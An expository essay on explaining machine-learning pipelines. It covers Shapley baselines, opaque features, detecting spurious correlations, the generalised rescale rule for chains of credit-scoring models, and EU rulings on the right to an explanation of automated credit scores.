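An analyst who explains a model also has to decide which quantity to explain. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) trained a model to predict death using American health surveys from 1999 to 2008, then tested it on surveys from 2009 to 2014. They deliberately recorded weight in pounds instead of kilograms in some of the later surveys. Attributions for the model's predictions kept the same general shape, so the mistake was hard to spot. When they explained the model's error on each person instead, weight stood out as a cause of many wrong predictions among people who had died. The mistake was still hard to see among survivors, because the model associates higher weight with a lower risk of death and the inflated weights only made its correct predictions more confident.

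The explanation also depends on the baseline, and a single baseline can produce strange results. Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier by comparing a photograph with an all-black image. Dark pixels received little credit even where they looked important, because replacing a dark pixel with a black one changes almost nothing. Averaging the attributions over 1,000 random training images used as baselines gave the dark pixels a more sensible share of the credit.

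Someone has to decide which cases to average over. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts whether a person will die within fifteen years. The network ranks a person who died above one who survived 87.2% of the time. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex carried a lot of weight in the explanation. When they compared him with older men instead, sex dropped out of the explanation, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more, because fewer older people are active.

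A linear model with invented numbers shows how this happens. In the general population, the average age is 48, half of people are male and 70% are physically active. The older men have an average age of 70, and 30% of them are active.

| The man's features | Compared with the general population | Compared with older men |
|---|---|---|
| Age 74 (0.08 per year) | 0.08 × (74 − 48) = +2.08 | 0.08 × (74 − 70) = +0.32 |
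| Male (0.4) | 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.20 | 0.4 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Physically active (−0.5) | −0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = −0.15 | −0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = −0.35 |
| Total | +2.13 | −0.03 |

The first column shows why his risk is far above the population average, and the second shows why it is slightly below the average for men near his age. A doctor advising him would probably find the second more useful.

Chen and colleagues recommend grouping people by meaningful features that they cannot change, such as age and sex, and using the matching group as the baseline. In their tests, this baseline identified the important features for older men better than a general-population baseline did. However, the tests hid features by replacing them with the average values for older men, which favoured the older-men baseline. The results therefore support using the method to compare a man with other older men, but do not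 show that this is the right comparison to make.

The recommendation could hide discrimination by a lender. Suppose the lender's model subtracts 0.4 from every woman's score, and higher scores make approval more likely. If the lender compares a woman only with other women, her attribution for sex is zero. The attribution shows the full 0.4 reduction only if the baseline consists entirely of men.

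## Why opacity at an early stage reaches later explanations, and when it does not

An applicant whose sex has a share of zero in a prediction can misread that figure if she doesn't know that the lender compared her only with other women. Sokol and Flach claim that explanations of the later parts of a pipeline depend on explanations of the earlier parts, and cases like this make the claim plausible. They support it with a general point about pipelines and a much stronger example about features.

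People often understand what something does without understanding what it depends on. So although predictions depend on models and models on data, their explanations need not depend on one another in the same way. Sokol and Flach use a light switch to illustrate two levels of understanding. Someone with functional understanding knows that flipping the switch turns on the bulb, while someone with structural understanding also knows that closing the circuit heats the filament. A loan applicant who learns that paying off one loan would have got her approved has a functional understanding of the model, at least in her own case, and she doesn't need to know how the lender collected its data on 40,000 loans to have it.

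Structural understanding more often requires the earlier stages. Sokol and Flach cite the vision researcher David Marr, who argued that nobody can understand bird flight by studying feathers alone, because the structure of feathers makes sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics. But Marr also thought that the levels of explanation are only loosely related and that one or two of them are enough for some phenomena.

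### The argument about features

The example about features, in which incomprehensible data attributes make later explanations opaque, amounts to this argument:

1. An explanation of a model or a prediction uses the model's features as its terms.
2. The reader does not understand those features.
3. A reader who doesn't understand an explanation's terms doesn't understand the explanation.
4. Therefore the reader does not understand the explanation.

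The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it in a particular case has to reject one of them.

A reader nearly always needs to understand the terms in an explanation, but there are exceptions. Suppose missed payments have a share of +1.5 in the applicant's score and `occ_grp_7` has a share of +0.02. The applicant can see that `occ_grp_7` hardly mattered without knowing what it means. Opaque features harm an explanation less when their shares are small, provided that the rest of it is readable.

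Whether the reader understands the features depends on who she is and what resources she has. Explanations use the model's features by default, but the lender can often change that. Four things about a feature may be opaque, and they affect different explanations.

| What is opaque | Example | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's meaning | `occ_grp_7` = 1, without a key | Attributions, rules, plots and counterfactuals that use the column | Similar cases in readable form; the readable parts of an attribution |
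| The value's origin | "Missed payments: 2", from a bureau that doesn't disclose how it corrects entries | An answer to "why 2?"; a well-founded challenge to the entry | The feature's share in the score; a counterfactual about the model |
| The transformation | "Years at this address: 4", which software filled in | The link between the number and the applicant's life | The share of the number that the model received |
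| The choices behind it | Default as the target instead of money lost | A judgement on whether the score is a good reason to refuse her | An account of how the model reached the score |

An applicant will notice that she can't read `occ_grp_7`, and she can ask about it. The other three kinds of opacity are easier to miss. If the lender logged two agreed deferrals as missed payments, "Missed payments: 2" is still readable, and its attribution is still correct for the number the model received. A counterfactual such as "one missed payment fewer would have got you the loan" is correct too, but it could lead her to wait for old entries to expire when she should ask the lender to correct its records. She might spot the invented four years at her address because she knows how long she has lived there, but she has no similar knowledge to check the lender's choice of target against.

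Sokol and Flach's example concerns the kind of opacity readers are most likely to notice. An explanation in readable terms can do more harm if it leaves the reader confident in a wrongly recorded value.

### Undoing a known transformation

When the feature itself is unreadable, the lender can sometimes work backwards from it. Suppose it combines income and debt, both in standard deviations from the average, into two components:

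$$c_1 = 0.6\,\text{income} + 0.8\,\text{debt} \qquad c_2 = -0.8\,\text{income} + 0.6\,\text{debt}$$

The numbers 0.6, 0.8 and so on are called loadings. If the risk score is $2c_1 + c_2$, substituting the two definitions gives the weights of the original features:

$$2c_1 + c_2 = (1.2 - 0.8)\,\text{income} + (1.6 + 0.6)\,\text{debt} = 0.4\,\text{income} + 2.2\,\text{debt}$$

Take an applicant whose income is 0.5 below the average and whose debt is 1.5 above it, with the average applicant as the baseline.

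| Feature | Value | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| $c_2$ | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Total in components | | | 3.1 |
| Income | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Debt | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Total in original features | | | 3.1 |

The explanation in components shows two unnamed features contributing similar amounts. When it is expressed in the original features, her debt accounts for all of her score and her low income slightly reduces it. This means the model assigns higher risk to people who earn more when their debts are the same, which is odd. There may be a good reason for this or a fault in the data, but nobody could have raised the question from the weights 2 and 1 alone.

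Counterfactuals benefit even more from being stated in the original features. Lowering $c_1$ by 1 while keeping $c_2$ fixed would cut her score by 2, but she would have to owe 0.8 less and earn 0.6 less. She could get the same result by reducing her debt by about 0.91 without changing her income.

Translating the weights requires only the loadings, so it works even if the lender discards $c_2$ and scores people with $2c_1$, which equals 1.2 times income plus 1.6 times debt. But recovering a person's income and debt requires both components. A $c_1$ of 0.9 fits this applicant, but also someone with average debts and an income 1.5 above the average.

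Without the loadings, neither translation is possible. An outsider who knows that the components came from a standard principal component analysis can work out that the squares of the original weights add up to 2² + 1² = 5. But the weight could be all on debt or all on income, and either weight could be negative. Users of the fraud dataset with the nameless features V1 to V28 are in this position.

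The method takes little work if the lender has kept the loadings, but the lender may not want to publish them. The simple substitution also requires a linear model. If the effect of one component depends on the other, the lender generally can't get the correct Shapley values by dividing the components' shares in proportion to the loadings, and has to recalculate the values for the original features.

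### Explaining preprocessing and model as one function

To do that, the lender can treat the preprocessing and the model as a single function. If $t$ is the preprocessing and $f$ is the model, it explains

$$g(x) = f(t(x))$$

where $x$ is the form the applicant filled in. For each coalition in the Shapley formula, the software mixes her answers with those on a baseline form before preprocessing instead of after it. Nobody has to invert anything, so this works for groupings, totals and other steps that lose information.

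It also avoids two of the problems with encoding and missing values. The applicant gives her region as one answer, so it counts as one player even if the lender stores it in several columns, and its share needs no later correction. A blank answer is also a legitimate input. If she left her years at her address blank, the lender can compare her score with the one she would have received had she given the true figure.

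The method helps even with features that look impossible to interpret. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a sparse linear model trained on complex embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an input such as a text or an image. The model is transparent but no longer interpretable, and they think reasoning about it offers little help. That is fair if the reader has only the model, but someone who can also run the network that produces the embeddings can delete a sentence from an applicant's letter and see how the score changes.

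Sokol and Vogt warn that explanations may not be truthful to a model when they represent the data differently from the model. Here every score comes from the real preprocessing and model, so the explanation is truthful about the two together. But a letter with a missing sentence, or a form that mixes two people's answers, can be as unrealistic as the house in two neighbourhoods.

General-purpose attribution methods can explain such a combination, but Chen and colleagues point out that they need a lot of computation and that their sampling makes the results vary. A form with ten fields has 1,024 coalitions. With 100 baseline forms, the software would have to run the whole pipeline 102,400 times, which takes about 17 minutes at a hundredth of a second per run. The lender can shorten this by sampling the coalitions, but the same applicant might then get slightly different shares each time. Whoever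 produces the explanation must also be able to run every step with the averages and medians saved from training, because standardising the applicant's income using only her own form would always make it exactly average.

The function $g$ leaves out any step the lender applied only to its past loans. If the analyst dropped borrowers under 21 who had no bureau record, that step shaped the model but is not used to score a new applicant. An applicant under 21 could receive a complete explanation of $g$ and still not know that the training data included only 84 people her age.

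### Showing similar cases

An explanation can also avoid unreadable features by showing the applicant similar borrowers instead. Sokol and Flach suggest explaining a model with typical examples, provided that the data are comprehensible. The lender's application forms would meet this condition, but a row of the fraud dataset would give an investigator 28 more unnamed numbers.

Some evidence suggests that examples can compete with attributions. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues, attributions were no more effective on image tasks than the nearest training images. Comparing two loan applications takes more work, though, than comparing two photographs, which most people can do at a glance.

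The lender still has to decide what counts as similar, and that depends on preprocessing. Suppose the applicant earns $25,040 and has missed two payments. Borrower A earned $25,140 and missed five, and borrower B earned $26,040 and missed two. If the software measures distance on the raw numbers, A is closer, because the $100 difference in income is smaller than B's $1,000 difference and the three extra missed payments barely affect the distance. If it first divides the incomes by their standard deviation of $12,000, the income differences shrink to less than 0.1 and B is closer. The applicant would then see B instead of A as the precedent for her case, but she couldn't learn the reason from the form.

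Similar cases also don't identify which detail mattered, and showing one borrower's records to another raises privacy problems. The lender could remove names or alter details, but each alteration makes the case a less faithful example.

### Finding earlier faults from later explanations

Opacity at an early stage does not always carry forward, because an explanation of the model can sometimes reveal a fault in the data. In Chen and colleagues' test with weights in pounds in the health surveys, attributions for the model's error revealed the mistake among people who had died, though not clearly among survivors.

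An example with invented numbers shows where the difference comes from. Suppose someone weighs 80 kg but the data list 176. The model associates higher weight with a lower risk of death, so its predicted risk falls from 30% to 10%. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Error with 80 | Error with 176 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
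| The person died | 1.20 | 2.30 | +1.10 |
| The person survived | 0.36 | 0.11 | −0.25 |

An analyst who searches for causes of error has no reason to suspect the survivors' weights.

This method requires the outcomes, so a lender that predicts default within 24 months would have to wait up to two years to use it on new loans. This particular mistake would also have been easier to find by comparing average weights, since the average would more than double between one survey and the next. Explanations of error are more useful for changes that a summary of the data doesn't make obvious. In the unaltered data from the same surveys, Chen and colleagues found that blood lead contributed far more to the model's errors in the later data than in the training data. The attribution doesn't show whether the measurements or the population had changed, so someone would have to go back to the data to find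 out.

Chen and colleagues knew about the pounds and coloured their plots by survey. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists look for faults without such help. They altered census data, trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000, and gave each participant either SHAP plots or plots of a model that adds up one curve per feature. They then asked the participants about the affected features by name.

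| Fault in the data | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the mean, 38, for 10% of people with high incomes | 4 of 11 |
| Weekly hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| The same information on education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Three different labels for federal employees | 1 of 11 |

The features had ordinary names such as age and education, so the difficulty came from what had happened to the data. Some of the evidence was visible, because the false ages made the predictions jump at exactly 38. Eleven people are too few to estimate how often data scientists miss such faults, but the study shows that specialists can see the effect of a preprocessing error without recognising it.

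The plots may even discourage people from looking further. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, ran a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Compared with those who had no interpretability tools, practitioners with static plots spent a fifth as much time on the task, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem and required more mental effort. The researchers think this happens because people settle for an understanding that seems good enough, and a plot lets them reach that point sooner.

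### Faults that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a fault to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They studied spurious signals, which are correlated with an outcome in the training data but have no meaningful connection to it. For example, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so a model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

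They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to the associated class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class. They therefore knew which models were faulty when they judged the explanations. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss such faults because the test data tend to contain the same signal as the training data (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*).

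When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, four attribution methods highlighted it fairly well. On the hand X-rays, the average similarity between their maps and an ideal map of the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the maps for a sound model also resembled the ideal map, with similarities from 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. The methods performed poorly on the blur even when the researchers knew about it.

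To imitate an engineer who doesn't know about the signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound models on images without it. They concluded that the methods gave no warning of the tag or the stripes, but their figures for the tag are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the maps on the hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. However, an engineer with only the faulty model would have nothing to compare its maps with and might not notice anything unusual.

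The user study is more direct. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. SmoothGrad is an attribution method, and TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept the user specifies. The training examples were the ones that most influenced a prediction.

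| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

By median rating, only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty model, and only with a warning. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV still rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated both the same. The explanations may have made people uneasy without showing them what was wrong.

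Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than people can see. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on models it had not encountered. With attribution maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and at least 98% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it did almost as well with images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it, although a person would see nothing suspicious in those maps.

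This result undermines the idea that the information is absent, but it does little to help an engineer with an unknown fault. The classifier learned from dozens of models that Cardozo and colleagues had deliberately made faulty in the same way, so somebody had to know the signal in advance. Sokol and Flach also require an explanation to give the reader understanding, and a pattern that no person can perceive doesn't do that.

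Later tests are more encouraging. Sun (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, found that SHAP and an inherently interpretable model called Attri-Net could reliably identify faulty behaviour. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) automates the search by looking for concepts that recur in the explanations of many recordings. In its tests, classifiers had learned four of five planted signals. The method clearly described three of the four and raised no false alarms. It described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound, which might not be enough for an engineer to find the problem in the recordings.

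Delzer and Bender tested a similar approach for images, which clusters attribution maps so that a person can look for different strategies. They found that it struggled with complex features and very rare groups of cases. They also cite cases where explanations exposed faults that were far from obvious, including an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The tag is a favourable case because anyone who sees it highlighted can recognise it as irrelevant, whereas a median income in a loan file looks like any other income.

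### The form of the claim that survives

Sokol and Flach's example holds if we add a condition. An explanation that uses features a reader doesn't understand will be opaque to her to the extent that those features matter, unless somebody translates them or explains the prediction in other terms. But not every later explanation depends on an explanation of the earlier stages. For example, the applicant can understand how to get a loan approved without knowing where the lender's data came from.

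An applicant can't infer from a clear explanation that the earlier stages of the pipeline were sound. The experiments on planted faults are a reason for caution even when specialists do the checking, and most applicants have neither the outcomes nor the data that would help them check. Their best protection is a direct account of the data and preprocessing.

Whether anyone can provide that account, or translate the features, often depends on who owns the earlier stage. The lender can save its own loadings, run its own preprocessing and open its own files. But if one feature is a credit score bought from another company, the lender may be unable to do any of this for that feature.

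## Explaining a chain of models owned by different organisations

A bank that buys credit scores from another company can tell a refused applicant that her score was low. But the score is also a prediction, and perhaps neither she nor the bank knows what went into it. This is a chain of models, in which the output of one model is an input to the next.

Suppose a credit bureau calculates its score from the length of a person's credit history in months and the number of payments she has missed:

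$$\text{score} = 600 + 2 \times \text{months of history} - 50 \times \text{missed payments}$$

The bank combines the score with her utilisation, the percentage of her credit limits that she is using:

$$\text{result} = 0.01 \times \text{score} - 0.02 \times \text{utilisation}$$

A higher result is better, and the bank approves anyone who gets at least 5.

| | Applicant | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
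| Months of history | 60 | 120 | −60 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Utilisation | 80 | 30 | +50 |
| Credit score | 620 | 840 | −220 |
| Bank's result | 4.6 | 7.8 | −3.2 |

The bank can easily explain its own model. The score contributes 0.01 × −220 = −2.2, and utilisation contributes −0.02 × 50 = −1.0. Over two thirds of the explanation therefore concerns a score the applicant can't inspect, and the bank can't break that score down for her because it doesn't have the bureau's formula.

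Scores of this kind are common. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 US Federal Trade Commission study in which one data broker held 3,000 pieces of information on nearly every American consumer, and another added three billion records to its databases each month. They also note that many newer scores fall outside American laws on credit reports and equal access to credit.

### Passing the score's share back to the bureau

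Chen and colleagues propose that the bank send the score's share to the bureau, which divides that share among its own features. They call the method the generalised rescale rule.

The bureau first works out how much each feature contributed to the difference in scores. The shorter history accounts for 2 × −60 = −120 points and the missed payments for −50 × 2 = −100 points. The bank has attributed −2.2 to a difference of −220 points, so each point is worth 0.01 in the bank's result. The bureau then multiplies each feature's contribution by 0.01.

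| Feature | Contribution to the score | Share in the bank's result |
|---|---|---|
| Months of history | −120 | −1.2 |
| Missed payments | −100 | −1.0 |
| Utilisation | | −1.0 |
| Total | −220 | −3.2 |

The applicant now has an explanation in terms of her own records, and the bureau hasn't had to give the bank its model.

A bank may buy several scores. For a single baseline, the final share of feature $i$ is

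$$a_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\,\frac{s_j}{z_j - z'_j}$$

where $z_j$ is the applicant's value for score $j$, $z'_j$ is the baseline's, $s_j$ is the share that the bank gave to the score, and $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the difference between the two scores. The fraction is the rate of exchange, 0.01 in the example.

The rule preserves totals because the contributions to each score add up to the difference in that score. Adding the final shares over all the features gives

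$$\sum_i a_i = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{z_j - z'_j}\sum_i c_{ij} = \sum_j s_j$$

so the features behind a score receive exactly the share that the bank gave to the score. If the applicant and the baseline have the same score, the fraction is 0/0, and the rule sets it to zero. This doesn't disturb the total, because a score that is the same for both has no share to pass on.

Features that the bank uses directly, like utilisation, keep their shares. If a feature enters the chain twice, its total share is the sum of the two. For example, if the bank also subtracted 0.1 for each missed payment, the applicant's two missed payments would have a direct share of −0.2 and an indirect share of −1.0, or −1.2 altogether.

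The same step works for longer chains. If the bureau had bought one of its inputs from a data broker, it would send that input's share to the broker. Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the total stays the same at every step. If the broker refused to take part, the applicant would see the broker's score as one unexplained item among readable ones.

### When the shares are only approximate

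If every model in the chain is linear, the rule generally gives the exact Shapley values. Otherwise it is an approximation.

The toy model from the first section, which adds up missed payments and other loans and forgives the first one, shows the difference. We can write it as a chain of two steps:

$$z = x_1 + x_2 - 1 \qquad f = \max(0, z)$$

The value of $z$ is 2 for the applicant with two missed payments and one other loan, and −1 for the baseline applicant with a clean record. Between the baseline and this applicant, $z$ rises by 3 and the risk score $f$ rises by 2, so each unit of $z$ accounts for ⅔ of a unit of $f$.

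| Feature | Contribution to $z$ | Share under the rule | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Other loans | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley value splits the discount for the first blemish equally, taking half a point off each feature's contribution. The rule reduces each contribution by a third, so the feature with the larger contribution gets the larger discount.

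Writing the model as two steps instead of one changes the explanation but not the predictions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to satisfy implementation invariance, the requirement that models with identical behaviour get identical attributions. In their 2022 *Nature Communications* version, which renames the method G-DeepSHAP, they also describe it as biased relative to the exact Shapley values and present the bias as a trade-off for speed.

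The rule can give wrong values even in a linear chain. Suppose a second applicant has 170 months of history and two missed payments. Her score is 600 + 340 − 100 = 840, the same as the baseline's, so the bureau has no share to divide between her two features, and both get zero. The exact values are +1.0 for her long history and −1.0 for the missed payments. An explanation under the rule would not show her that the missed payments lowered her score by 100 points.

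Errors can be much larger if the bank uses a sharp threshold. Suppose its model returns 1 for a score of at least 620 and 0 for anything lower. An applicant with 59 months of history and two missed payments scores 618, and a baseline with 10 months and no missed payments scores 620. The applicant's score is 2 points lower than the baseline's and the result is 1 lower, so each point is worth 0.5.

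| Feature | Contribution to the score | Share under the rule | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of history | +98 | +49 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −100 | −50 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The total is right, but shares of 49 and −50 make no sense for a model whose output is always 0 or 1. Tree-based models are also made of thresholds, although those that combine many trees usually have smaller steps than this one. Chen and colleagues average the shares over many baselines, which also helps, but if this were one of 100 baselines, it would still add 0.49 and −0.50 to the averages. How often this matters in practice would have to be tested.

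### A simulated bank with two bought-in scores

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on applications from real homeowners for a line of credit secured on their homes. FICO released the anonymised data for a competition on explainable machine learning, and the task is to predict whether each applicant will repay within two years. The researchers removed one feature, an external risk estimate, because it was an opaque score itself. They divided the other 22 among three models:

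| Model | Type | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | Tree-based | 3 features on when the applicant opened accounts |
| Credit score | Neural network | 9 features, mostly on late payments and the length and size of the credit record |
| Bank | Tree-based | The other 10 features and both scores |

The bank's model ranked a random good risk above a random bad one 68.1% of the time, which is only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing.

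When the researchers explained the bank's model alone, the two scores were among the most important features. Passing the scores' shares back to their inputs showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the number of months since the applicant had opened her oldest account, with an older account counting in her favour. The credit score relied on the number of months since her last late payment.

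The second finding is odd because a low number of months since a late payment counted in the applicant's favour, whereas lenders usually prefer late payments to be further in the past. The data may use a special low code for people who have never paid late, which the model treats as a very small number of months. If so, an applicant could wrongly conclude from the explanation that a recent late payment helped them. The rule assigns shares to the features as the first model received them, so someone still has to undo the preprocessing.

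To test accuracy, the researchers explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants, using 100 baselines. They replaced the five features with the largest positive shares and measured how far the prediction fell, then replaced those with the largest negative shares and measured how far it rose. A good explanation picks out features that change the prediction a lot when replaced. The researchers compared the rule with three methods that need access to every model in the chain: KernelSHAP and IME, which estimate Shapley values by sampling, and LIME.

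The rule did about as well as KernelSHAP and IME and was several orders of magnitude faster. It was also considerably more accurate than LIME and an order of magnitude faster. So the approximation seems to have reduced accuracy little on this chain. The test is fairly coarse, though, since it checks whether an explanation finds the right five features out of 22, and it could miss an error like the one between 1.33 and 1.5.

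The simulation was also easier than a real chain. One team built all three models from one dataset, so the records matched and nothing had to be kept confidential. According to the appendix of the preprint by Chen and colleagues, the "fraud" model was trained to predict repayment, like the other two, and the team calculated the two scores for the same people whose data had trained the models producing them. Scores tend to look more reliable for such people than for new ones, so the bank's model may have relied on them too heavily. The experiment also included no applicants, so it didn't test whether people understood the longer explanation better than "your score was low".

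The rule has done well on another kind of chain. Chen and colleagues used a neural network to turn images of handwritten digits into features, then trained a tree-based model on them to pick out the zeros. The intermediate features have no names to show a reader, but the rule can pass their shares back to the pixels. When the researchers replaced the most important tenth of the pixels, the rule outperformed KernelSHAP and LIME and roughly matched IME, and it was again at least ten times faster.

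Keeping the intermediate shares can also be useful. In a third experiment, five neural networks predicted deaths in the American health surveys, and another model combined their predictions. When the combining model was tree-based, a higher predicted risk from one of the five networks lowered the final prediction. An explanation in terms of the original features alone would hide this, and anyone who assumed that a higher risk score always raises the final prediction would miss it. A bank that found such a pattern in a score it had bought would probably want to know the reason before using the score to refuse credit.

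### What the companies would have to share

The method requires the companies to cooperate and use the same baselines. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with the person who scores 840, but the bureau compares her with someone who scores 750, with 100 months of history and one missed payment. The bureau's contributions are −80 points for history and −50 for the missed payment. At the bank's rate of 0.01 per point, these add up to −1.3, but the score's share is −2.2, so 0.9 is left unexplained.

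If the baselines are real people, both companies need records on the same individuals. The companies could agree on an invented person instead, but an explanation that averages over 100 baselines would need 100 invented people. The bank would also have to send a separate share for each baseline, because the rate of exchange can differ between baselines when its model isn't linear.

The companies can keep their models private, as Chen and colleagues stress, but the numbers they exchange can reveal a good deal about those models. The bank knows that the two scores are 620 and 840, and it learns that history accounts for −1.2 of the −2.2. It can therefore work out that history lowered the applicant's score by 120 points. If the explanation also shows that she has 60 months of history and the baseline has 120, the bank knows that each month adds 2 points. A similar calculation gives 50 points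 for a missed payment. The bureau learns how much the bank relies on its score.

Each explanation of a neural network would reveal less, though a bank that collected thousands of explanations might be able to build a reasonable imitation of the network. The companies could forbid this by contract, but a bureau worried about imitation may still prefer not to take part.

The bank also has to trust the bureau's arithmetic. It can check that the shares it gets back add up to −2.2, but shares of −0.2 and −2.0 would pass that check too. A careless or dishonest bureau could therefore understate the effect of a feature it would rather not discuss, such as the applicant's neighbourhood.

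Chen and colleagues suggest that their method may be better suited to finding faults in models and generating scientific hypotheses than to high-stakes decisions. For those decisions, they recommend exact methods or models that people can read directly. A refused loan is a high-stakes decision for the applicant. They add that neither alternative is feasible when companies keep their models secret, and they see their method as a promising direction for such cases. Their argument is reasonable, but they take the secrecy as given, and a law could change how much a company may keep secret.

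### The gap that the SCHUFA ruling closed

In the European Union, the main law on this question is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where such a decision is allowed, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights are awkward to apply to a chain of models because, for example, one company may calculate a credit score and another may use it to refuse a loan.

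The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case after the private German company whose credit information was at issue. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which elements it had taken into account and how it had weighted them, claiming that these were trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

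The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision.

SCHUFA's position would have left her unable to get an explanation of the score from either company. If the score is merely preparatory, the agency hasn't made a decision and doesn't owe her an explanation of the logic. The bank has made a decision, but it generally can't explain the score because it doesn't have the information. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and avoided it by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

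The ruling also means that calculating such a score is prohibited in principle unless an exception applies, such as a contract that makes it necessary, a law that authorises it, or the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides a valid exception.

A feature attribution can't settle whether a bank draws strongly on a score, because the score's share depends on the baseline. In the worked example, the score accounts for −2.2 of the −3.2, but its share would be zero if the baseline had the same score as the applicant. The finding in the SCHUFA case concerned what banks usually do when a score is low. By that test, the score's role in the example looks less determining, since with a utilisation of 30 instead of 80 the applicant would have got 5.6 and received her loan despite the same low score.

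The condition could also reopen the gap. A bank might buy five scores that together settle most applications, though none is decisive alone. Each agency could then argue that the bank doesn't draw strongly on that agency's score, while the bank still can't explain any of the five. The judgment concerned a single score and doesn't address this case.

### What a scoring company has to explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addresses what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, told her that certain social and demographic data had received equal weight. It said that it didn't have to tell her more, because its methods were a trade secret.

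An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was insufficient. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had provided nothing further. CK challenged that decision before the administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. In the expert's view, she needed at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
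- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that she had received for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The last item is a request for the groupings applied in preprocessing. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

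There was good reason to want a check, because the information CK received indicated that she had very good credit, although the company had actually assessed her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process meets this standard.

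The judgment therefore supports explaining the actual process, but a company can't comply by sending the applicant a complete record of its pipeline. A log of every filter and encoder would be accurate, and useful to an auditor, but few applicants could use it to dispute a refusal.

The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. It does not require feature attributions. In a chain, a counterfactual has a practical advantage over the rescale rule, because the two companies exchange a single number and don't need to agree on a baseline. The bank can tell the bureau that the applicant would have needed a score of 660, since 0.01 × 660 − 0.02 × 80 = 5. The bureau can reply that she would have scored 670 with one fewer missed payment.

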